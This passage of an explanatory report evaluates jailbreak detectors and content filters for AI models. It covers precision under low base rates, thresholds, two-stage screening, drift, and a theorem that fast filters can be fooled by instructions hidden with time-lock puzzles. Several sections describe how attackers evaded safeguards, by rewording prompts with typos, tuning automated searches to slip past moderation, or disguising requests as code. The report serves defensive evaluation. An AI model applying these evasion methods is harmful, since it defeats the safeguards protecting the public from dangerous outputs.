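Precision can also mislead if attacks make up a larger share of the test than of real traffic. On a test of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same classifier would catch 950 attacks and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 99 percent, compared with 0.9 percent on the vendor's traffic.

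Researchers often compare detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on the base rate or on any threshold. But it averages over every false-positive rate, including rates of 20 or 50 percent that no vendor would accept for blocking.

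A detector's test scores can mislead when real attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a problem related to jailbreaking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent while it uses tools such as email. One of their detectors had a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.879, but when 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6 percent, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1 percent were attacks, precision fell to 0.4 percent. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets.

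Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues ran an existing monitoring prompt on two language models, one open and one commercial, and got AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934. But the open model flagged 17.3 percent of harmless sessions, while the commercial model flagged 3.8 percent. If 2 percent of sessions are attacks, precision is 9.6 percent for the open model and 32 percent for the commercial one.

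The choice of harmless examples affects a detector's measured precision about as much as the base rate does. The detector with 7.6 percent precision would have been at 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary, and at 3.9 percent if they had all resembled attacks. A published precision figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also describe their harmless data.

Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, if a detector flags none of *n* harmless cases, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which rules out only rates above about 0.4 percent. In the worked example, a rate of 0.4 percent would still mean 400,000 false alarms a day. To show a rate below 0.01 percent, a vendor needs at least 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

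### Thresholds set on the wrong data

A vendor chooses its threshold by running the classifier on a collection of harmless requests. If real users write differently from the people who wrote those requests, the false-positive rate in deployment will differ from the one the vendor measured.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four jailbreak detectors, four language models and twelve families of attack. All four detectors read signals from inside the language model. One, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.

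The researchers set each threshold to flag 5 percent of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in another collection, ToxicChat. MTK flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of these, depending on the language model. Because the researchers had used only 200 Dolly prompts to set each threshold, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9 percent, but most of the results were higher. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false positives, so the main cause was that real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly's, not the small sample size.

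Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3 and 5.5 percent but also lowered its detection rate. Much of its apparent performance had come from a threshold that was too low for real users. MTK's average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5 to 57 percent on Llama-2 and from 93 to 74 percent on Llama-3.

Detection rates also vary widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. SAA attacks add machine-generated text to the end of a request. On Llama-3, MTK ranked these attacks well above most harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2 percent of them at the 5 percent false-positive setting. On Llama-2, a slightly lower threshold raised detection of the same family from 11 to 100 percent, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. The attacks' scores had been bunched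 just below the original threshold.

At a stricter limit of 1 percent false positives, no combination of detector and language model caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average, and the worst caught 0.8 percent. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the detector caught none of the SAA attacks. A much simpler method, which measures how improbable a text is, caught all of them on three of the four models at the same limit. Its overall AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing, so anyone judging it by that score alone would have overlooked a useful detector.

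Adding examples of the missed attack doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA attacks, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA and also lowered the average for the other families from 47 to 9.5 percent. A vendor that updates its detector after each new jailbreak therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

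These results probably understate what a large vendor can achieve. The language models are small open ones with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Some attack families contain fewer than 50 prompts, and the researchers had to adapt two of the detectors to models they weren't designed for. They also counted attack prompts whether or not they produced anything harmful. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had called harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm. On the other hand, real attackers would try to evade the detectors, and the attackers in these tests did not.

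Anthropic's thresholds worked better. Cunningham and colleagues set them using real users' conversations from WildChat. They set three systems to flag 0.1 percent of those conversations, and on live traffic the systems flagged only 0.036 to 0.073 percent.

### Two checks in a row

Screening in stages saves compute and can reduce false alarms. The first check uses little compute, and many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second, more compute-intensive check instead of a refusal.

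Suppose the vendor in the example uses a first check that flags 99 percent of attacks and 5 percent of harmless conversations. It passes 9,900 attacks and about 5 million harmless conversations to a second check, so attacks make up roughly 1 in 500 of those conversations, compared with 1 in 10,000 originally. The second check flags 96 percent of these attacks and 0.2 percent of the harmless conversations. The vendor catches 9,504 attacks and has 9,999 false alarms, which is a precision of 49 percent. Together, the two checks have a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent (5 percent times 0.2 percent), far lower than the rate of either check alone.

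The multiplication works only if the two checks' errors are independent. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are unusual, because the first has already flagged them as suspicious. Both classifiers may well flag a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body. In the worst case, the first check forwards every harmless conversation that the second would flag if it checked all the traffic, so the first check saves computing but removes no false alarms. The vendor then has 199,980 false alarms (0.2 percent of 99,990,000), and its precision falls from 49 to 4.5 percent.

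Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash when used to detect cyberattack requests. The model wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary prompts but 14 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. A second check mostly receives these harder prompts, so its error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how it will perform.

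Correlated mistakes also weaken the combined protection of separate safeguards, such as trained refusal and a classifier. If the model refuses 90 percent of attacks and the classifier independently catches 95 percent, 50 of the 10,000 daily attacks get past both. If every attack the classifier misses also gets past the model, 500 do. OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" these safeguards.

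A second check can discard real attacks along with false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this in a related field, the review of network security alerts. In one set of systems, review by an AI model reduced false positives but also lowered the share of attacks detected from 53 percent to between 30 and 41 percent. A better-designed system gave the reviewing model fewer false alarms and more evidence about each attack. In that system, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without discarding any attack that the earlier stage had found. For jailbreak detection, this suggests giving the second check more evidence, such as the whole conversation, as well as a stronger model.

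### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the trade-offs of screening in practice. In 2025 it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The first version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer.

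According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, though participants in a public challenge still found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of live traffic. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 380,000 extra refusals.

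In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor with two checks. The first, a linear probe, calculates a score by multiplying the numbers the main model computes while writing its answer by fixed weights and adding up the results. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

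The probe produces a new score at every token, so a long harmless answer gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a flag. They also penalised confident mistakes on harmless text especially heavily during training. Without these two changes, considerably more attacks got through at the same false-positive setting.

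When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the probe alone was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests.

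The researchers compared the new system with three others. They counted a vulnerability as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
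| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two checks, both by classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two checks, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the system with two classifiers, the lighter one used about a third as much computing as the heavier one and ran on all traffic, while the heavier one ran on a tenth. Together they used about 43 percent of the computing needed to run the heavier classifier on everything. With the probe in front, which uses almost no computing, the heavier classifier runs on only 5.5 percent of traffic and accounts for almost all the computing. That is about an eighth of 43 percent, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1 percent to the computing used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. For the vendor with the $1 million bill, this would be about $10,000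 a day.

The new design contributed less to the reduction in refusals. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the more recent version with separate classifiers had already reached 0.073 percent. The system with two ordinary classifiers also flagged slightly less traffic than the one with the probe.

The 0.05 percent is the share of all queries, including any real attacks, that the system flagged during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. If 1 query in 10,000 were an attack, as in the worked example, at most 20 percent of the flags could be correct, and the false-positive rate would be between 0.04 and 0.05 percent. The trial covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful cybersecurity requests look much more like everyday programming, so a classifier for them would probably have to flag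 more harmless traffic to catch the same share of attacks.

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a strong result for a system that uses so little compute, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the one with two classifiers, the testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it had been as vulnerable as the system with separate classifiers, the chance would still have been about 12 percent.

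Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product, and the results depended on who did the testing. Participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Figures from Google and OpenAI

Google uses probes in its user-facing version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues developed theirs to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how the probe they selected for further experiments performed on several test sets.

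| Type of prompt | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% wrongly flagged |
| Direct requests for attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% missed |
| Attacks that another AI model disguised as stories | 42.5% missed |

These results come from test sets, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05 percent of live traffic. In the worked example, the probe would raise about 700,000 false alarms a day if it wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless conversations, which is far too many for blocking but manageable for a first check. Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the larger model only for the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash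 alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

To choose their threshold, the researchers weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks, so this weighting still treats a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm. In the worked example, one extra percentage point of false positives is about a million conversations and ten extra points of missed attacks is 1,000, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

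Long prompts led to both missed attacks and false alarms. A basic probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99 percent of attacks inside very long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changed the average. A probe that used the highest-scoring words missed none of these attacks but flagged 44 percent of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe, which uses the highest average score over ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3 percent of the attacks.

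OpenAI's fast first classifier flags prompts by topic, such as cybersecurity, rather than by signs of an attack. This filtering raises the share of attacks among the prompts that reach the slower reasoning model, but it also sends that model many legitimate security prompts. OpenAI's account of these safeguards gives no false-positive rate on live traffic.

OpenAI's closest figures measure trained refusal without the classifiers. On a test set of harmless biology requests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused 2.2 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1 percent, while Astra handled dangerous requests more safely. On computing requirements, OpenAI says only that a separate monitor, which checks Astra for unauthorised actions whenever it uses tools, comes at "significant compute cost".

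## Rewording, and jailbreaks of a new kind

A vendor can measure its classifiers only on attacks it already has. Attackers keep changing their prompts, so a classifier that catches 95 percent of a test set may catch a much smaller share of next month's attacks. How far the share falls depends on what the attackers change.

### Three ways a jailbreak prompt can be new

Someone could reword the detective-novel prompt, a page of invented scene-setting that ends in a blank, by changing a few words but keeping the scene. They could also keep the strategy but write a new story, set at a school play instead of a police station. Or they could find a new strategy that needs no scene at all.

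Exact matching, which compares a message with a list of known prompts, fails as soon as one character differs. A similarity check turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and flags any text whose numbers are close to those of a known jailbreak. A trained classifier can learn features that many jailbreak stories share. A check of the main model's internal state may detect a harmful request whatever the words around it. A check on the model's answer doesn't depend on the text around the request, however new that text is.

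| Check | Known prompt, reworded | Known strategy, new story | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Similarity of meaning | Should catch it | May catch it | Probably misses it |
| Trained classifier | Should catch it | Should usually catch it | Unreliable |
| Internal-state reading | Should catch it | Should usually catch it | Unreliable |
| Check on the answer | Catches it if the answer is recognisably harmful | Same | Same |

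### Small changes to a known prompt

An old version of ChatGPT had a safeguard that depended too heavily on wording. Shen and colleagues took five jailbreak prompts from each of their 11 largest groups and tried all 55 on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the prompts got answers to 68.5 percent of forbidden questions from the March version and 67.1 percent from the June version, but only 10.3 percent from the November 6 version. The success rate of the most effective prompt fell from 99.8 to 47.7 percent.

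OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, but the researchers inferred one. When they put a harmless question such as "what is the result of 1 + 1" into the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, the model still refused to answer. Without a jailbreak prompt, it answered forbidden questions about 42 percent of the time, roughly as often as before, since many of them asked for things like legal or financial advice. Adding a well-known jailbreak had therefore made an answer less likely, and the safeguard evidently recognised the jailbreak prompts rather than the harm in the questions.

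The researchers then introduced random typing errors into the prompts. In a prompt of 400 words, changing 1 percent means changing four words.

| Share of words changed | Success of the most effective prompt | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 51.7% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% | 27.9% |

Rewording restored most of the best prompt's earlier strength, but not the average prompt's. The average prompt did worse with 10 percent of its words changed than with 5 percent, perhaps because so many errors spoil the instructions. Even at 5 percent, it got slightly fewer answers than a plain question. Beating a prompt's original success rate took between seven and ten rewordings on average.

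This was one undisclosed safeguard in 2023. A vendor can now generate reworded copies of a known prompt and train a classifier on them. Without any rewording, three prompts from the smaller groups, which OpenAI may never have seen, still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on the November version.

Comparing meanings instead of words would deal with typing errors, but a check loose enough to catch a known strategy in a new story would also flag a lot of harmless role-play. When Shen and colleagues plotted their whole collection by meaning, most jailbreak prompts landed next to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character, which is also a common jailbreak strategy.

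The map probably exaggerates the overlap, because it reduces 384 numbers per prompt to two dimensions and the model that produced those numbers was trained to compare sentences in general, not to find jailbreaks. A classifier trained to find jailbreaks can separate prompts that appear close together on the map.

### How quickly a detector falls behind

A fixed classifier becomes less accurate as attacks and ordinary traffic change over time, which is called drift. To measure it, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after manual relabelling.

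The other 3,000 are simulated. The researchers had 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, which showed how users' votes changed, but no record of who used which prompt, so they drew ten prompts for each day. In half the draws they favoured prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and in the other half those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They then gave each prompt its own harmful question, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the questions.

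The researchers trained a detector, a small language model with three billion parameters, on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months. A vendor that receives 10,000 attacks a day would go from missing 20 of them to missing 550.

Retraining every week almost eliminated the problem. Having people label each week's requests would be far too expensive on real traffic, so the researchers used last week's detector to label them, treated its labels as correct and trained the next version on everything collected so far. This caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the same as with perfect human labels. The detector that was never retrained averaged 95.8 percent.

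Self-labelling works because the attacks change slowly. If a new prompt resembles last month's closely enough for the detector to label it correctly, the next version learns from it and can recognise something slightly more different. The method became unreliable when the researchers economised:

- With one week of human-labelled data at the start instead of a month, weekly self-labelling caught 97.3 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for human labels.
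- With the same short start and retraining every two months, it caught 95.5 percent, no more than a detector that was never retrained.
- When the researchers started with a full month but retrained only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, it did slightly worse than with no retraining at all.

Another objection to constant retraining is the computation it requires. *From static to adaptive* (2025) calls this prohibitive and proposes keeping a memory of past attacks instead. That assessment seems too pessimistic for a detector of this size, which Piet and colleagues trained on a single GPU. But their training set grows every week, and a vendor's traffic is vastly larger than theirs.

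The data also make the detector's task easier in two ways. The 3,000 simulated attacks use only 76 wrappings, each appearing about 40 times on average, so most of the attacks the detector has to catch are repeats. Each wrapping also enters the data only on the day it went viral. The study therefore shows how well a detector keeps up with prompts that have already spread, but gives much less evidence about how it handles the first few uses of a new one.

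The false-positive rates may also be underestimates. Piet and colleagues discarded the harmless prompts in the older collection because so many were role-play or world-building, which they considered unrepresentative of normal use. That was reasonable for estimating an average rate, but it removed many of the harmless prompts that most resemble jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues' most important assumption is that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't write prompts to get around it. They also leave out attacks that unfold over several messages and attacks written by a computer. But attackers can adapt to a detector without knowing it exists, because if they try many prompts and keep the ones that work, they are selecting prompts that the detector misses.

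There are signs that this happens. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected grew longer over time, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied also abandoned methods that had stopped working after a few days.

If attackers adapt, self-labelling can make the detector worse. An attack that gets past the detector enters the next training set labelled "harmless", and the next version learns to accept it. Such attackers also have less reason to change their prompts gradually, and the detector's own labels are trustworthy only when change is gradual. The vendor then needs labels from another source, such as human reviewers, outside reports like the one from Amazon, or a second system that makes different mistakes.

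### Recognising a new strategy

Piet and colleagues' active monitoring is such a second system. It tries a suspicious wrapping on other harmful questions, so it doesn't need earlier examples of similar wrappings. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months without retraining.

The researchers tested both systems on two kinds of computer-generated attack, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their data. The table covers only the prompts that got a harmful answer.

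| Attack | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The detector had been nearly perfect on familiar attacks, but its performance collapsed here, so a high score on earlier prompts doesn't show that a detector will catch new ones.

Active monitoring usually failed when it couldn't separate the jailbreak text from the harmful request inside it. Separating them worked for 95 percent of ordinary prompts but often failed when part of the text was nonsense. Active monitoring also missed weak jailbreaks and very long ones that filled the test model's memory. Its false alarms included harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse", and plain harmful questions that the test model would have answered without a jailbreak.

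For a vendor trying to stop a prompt from spreading, even a 51 percent chance of recognising it each time it succeeds is valuable. If those chances were independent, the system would have a 97 percent chance of recognising the prompt within five uses. But they are not independent, because a wrapping that confuses the system once will probably confuse it again. The system would therefore catch some new strategies almost immediately, but might miss others for a long time.

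The vendor also has to decide what a detection should trigger. When the researchers let active monitoring overrule the detector automatically, detection rose from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, but the false-positive rate rose from 1 to 1.1 percent. For the vendor with 100 million conversations a day and 10,000 attacks, that would catch about 10 more attacks and raise about 100,000 more false alarms. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to show possible new threats to analysts, who can add examples of the ones they confirm to the detector's training data.

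A different approach looks for novelty in a series of attacks instead of a single prompt. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any method the defender already knows. For each known method, they measure how far a new prompt's internal representation lies from the centre of that method's examples. They then calculate

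*p* = (1 + number of reference examples at least as far away) / (1 + number of reference examples)

Suppose a method has 99 reference examples. If 49 of them lie at least as far from the centre as the new prompt, *p* is 0.5 and the prompt looks typical of that method. If none do, *p* is 0.01 and the prompt looks atypical. The system scores each prompt as −log *p*, so less typical prompts score higher, and averages the scores over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the average is high for every known method three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another should not normally cause a lasting alarm, because the new prompts still fit a known method.

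This version recognised 46 percent of unfamiliar sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream recognised 65 percent, but old prompts could still affect its decisions after the attacker changed methods. Qian and colleagues also added each version to two existing detectors and sent every prompt that followed an alarm to stricter review. This intercepted 7 to 10 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

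The method assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack. Ordinary messages are also unlike any known jailbreak, so they could set off the alarm constantly on raw traffic. A vendor could apply the method to the flagged messages of a single account, but the account would need to send about a dozen of them before old evidence dropped out of the calculation. The method is much better suited to catching an attacker who is experimenting with a new technique than a user who pastes in a finished prompt once.

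### Separating the goal from the framing

A classifier that judges a prompt as a whole may miss a familiar harmful request because the story around it is unfamiliar. Active monitoring addresses this by splitting the text in two. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) similarly try to separate a request's goal from its framing, but they do it inside the model, where the two need not be in different sentences.

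The researchers take the distinction between goal and framing from psychology. People decide differently when told "90 percent survival" rather than "10 percent mortality", although the facts are the same. Similarly, reframing a request can turn a model's refusal into an answer even though the goal stays the same. To teach a system to tell goal from framing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts in related sets, some sharing a goal but differing in framing and others sharing a framing but differing in goal. They then trained a small network to turn the main model's internal state into two lists of numbers, one similar for prompts with the same goal and the other similar for prompts with the same framing.

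Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It learns what harmless framings look like from about 1,200 examples and flags any prompt whose framing is unusual. The better of its two variants was right 74 to 94 percent of the time on eight small open models, compared with 59 to 75 percent for JBShield, an earlier internal-state detector. Because FrameShield doesn't depend on the goal, it should also work when a known framing carries a new harmful request.

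It is still far from ready for vendors to use for blocking. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 percent of harmless framings exceed it. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 5 million false alarms. The harmless examples were also curated or machine-written, and thresholds set on such data tend to flag real users' prompts more often. An unusual framing is also not evidence of harm, since a novelist may write one every day.

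The separation is also only partial. On Llama-3, differences in framing explained 22 percent of the variation in the framing list, and differences in goal still explained 18 percent. The researchers did not aim for complete separation, because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

An attacker who adapts can still evade a detector that reads the model's internal state. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, argues that detectors that inspect one fixed layer of the model are brittle against attackers who know how they work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded up to 53 percent of the time in settings where the JBShield paper had reported no successes. A rebuilt detector held the strongest attacker to a 7 percent success rate but needed 13 times as much computation. These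 adaptive attackers know far more about the system than a vendor's customers normally do.

### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

A successful jailbreak ends in a harmful answer, so a check on the model's output can catch a strategy that nobody has seen before, provided that the answer is recognisably harmful.

In an early test in 2023, Shen and colleagues added three outside filters to ChatGPT, with discouraging results. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked the answers, lowered the average success rate of jailbreak prompts by 9.1 percentage points, from 68.5 percent. The other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the moderation service because the test questions included requests for legal and financial advice, while the service looked for categories such as hate and violence.

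A newer comparison, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable to filters. It tested ten published attack methods on seven language models, using 417 harmful requests, and applied six filters to both the prompts and the answers where the filter supported both. Most earlier studies had tested attacks on models without filters, which made the attacks look more dangerous than they would be against a complete system.

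The table shows two of the attacks. The first automatically searches for a wording that works, and it succeeded on Mistral-7B 98 percent of the time when no filter was in place. The second disguises the request as a programming task, and it succeeded on GPT-4o 71 percent of the time.

| Attack | Filter | Flagged on the prompt | Flagged on the answer | Missed by both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
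| Search for a wording | OpenAI moderation | 71% | 34% | 28% |
| Search for a wording | LlamaGuard | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| Search for a wording | o3 | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| Disguised as programming | OpenAI moderation | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Disguised as programming | LlamaGuard | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| Disguised as programming | o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% |

In the first attack, the harmful request remains fairly readable, so the input check catches more than the output check. In the second, the disguise hides the request from the two weaker filters, but the answer reveals it. The two checks together catch more than either alone. But the output figures include attempts that the model refused, so they don't measure how often a filter recognises a harmful answer.

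The strongest filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which missed at most 9 percent of attempts for any combination of attack and language model. The researchers suggest that its reasoning helps it recognise harmful content however it is disguised, an ability vendors need against new strategies.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. However, one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in a control test, which weakens that conclusion. The harmless requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, and o3 wrongly flagged 14 percent of them, LlamaGuard 6 percent and OpenAI's service 5 percent. Checking a conversation with o3 cost about one cent, which would come to roughly $1 million a day for 100 million daily conversations. The researchers measured that cost on attacks with several messages,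 though, which are longer than many ordinary conversations.

The attacks in the main test were not designed to beat filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed the automated search to continue until the answer also got past OpenAI's moderation service. The search's success rate rose from 28.4 to 88.3 percent, compared with 97.6 percent without a filter. The average search took 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0.

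The researchers take this as evidence that filters make attacks harder. Here the filter made them only slightly harder, because an attacker who took it into account recovered most of what it had blocked. The result covers one filter and one small open model, and the attacker could keep trying without losing an account.

### The limits of a filter weaker than the model

So far, each failure leaves open the possibility that a better filter would have caught the attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their argument starts from four premises:

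1. The filter runs much faster than the model. If a vendor had a safe filter as powerful as the model, it could use the filter in the model's place, and if the filter were that powerful, the vendor would have to make the filter itself safe.
2. The filter reads the prompt but not the model's internals. Its developers may question the model as often as they like during training.
3. There are a great many possible innocent prompts, and the filter has to let almost all of them through. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
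4. Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a way to lock a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a long series of calculations, even with many computers working at once.

The fourth premise is the cryptographic assumption. In the researchers' puzzle, the key is the result of squaring a number many times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes.

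In a toy example with *n* = 55, we start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by 55. The remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the key is 16. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can divide 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, keep the remainder, 24, and raise 2 to the power 24 instead. The shortcut saves little here, but with enormous primes and a huge number of squarings, it lets the puzzle's maker calculate the key quickly while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. This assumes that no other shortcut exists. A quantum computer would break this version, although researchers have built others that might survive one.

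The proof uses the puzzle to hide a harmful instruction. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices, such as between two equally suitable words. The attacker locks the instruction in a puzzle and uses the locked message, which looks like random digits, to make those choices. The resulting prompt looks like an innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle and follows the instruction.

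A filter that could distinguish such prompts from innocent ones could also distinguish a locked message from random digits. That would take about as long as the puzzle requires (fourth premise), which is longer than the filter has (first premise). The filter has to treat both kinds of prompt alike, so it has to let both through (third premise).

The theorem proves only that such a model exists, and commercial models may not be like it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it searches innocent text for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They still consider the result a warning, because cryptographic weaknesses that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the idea to filters in commercial use, so the gap between a light filter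 and a stronger model is also a practical concern.

Everyday attacks, such as role-play prompts from public websites, are instead written in language that a filter can read, and the theorem doesn't determine what share of them a filter must miss. A vendor could catch 99.9 percent of the attacks it receives without contradicting the theorem, which only rules out the claim that no prompt could ever get through.

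Ball and colleagues' separate theorem about output checks applies even to filters that use more computing than the model. In the proof, an answer's harmfulness is locked in a puzzle, so a harmful answer looks exactly like a safe one. Such an answer might resemble a complicated business plan whose damage becomes clear only after somebody carries it out. Working instructions for a weapon are different, because an expert would recognise them on reading them. The researchers note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

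The theorem about prompts does not rule out defences that fall outside its premises. A probe that reads the model's internal state falls outside the second premise, because it can observe the model after the model has begun to unpack a hidden instruction. Offline monitoring can fall outside the first, because the vendor can use as much computing on a suspicious prompt as the model did. The vendor may then recognise the prompt before many other people use it.

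## Requests whose wording does not show intent, and the safety margin

A vendor can't detect intent that the text of a prompt doesn't show, however much computing it uses. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request to look for security weaknesses in a website. Of these, 990 own the site or have the owner's permission, and 10 plan to break in. Even a more accurate classifier, if it reads only the request, has to give all 1,000 the same score, so the vendor either turns away 990 legitimate users or helps 10 attackers.

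A dual-use request can serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. To tell which purpose a user has, the vendor needs information beyond the request's wording, such as the rest of the conversation, other activity on the account, or proof of who the user is. Without such information, the vendor can only choose how many legitimate requests to refuse.

### A plain claim of permission

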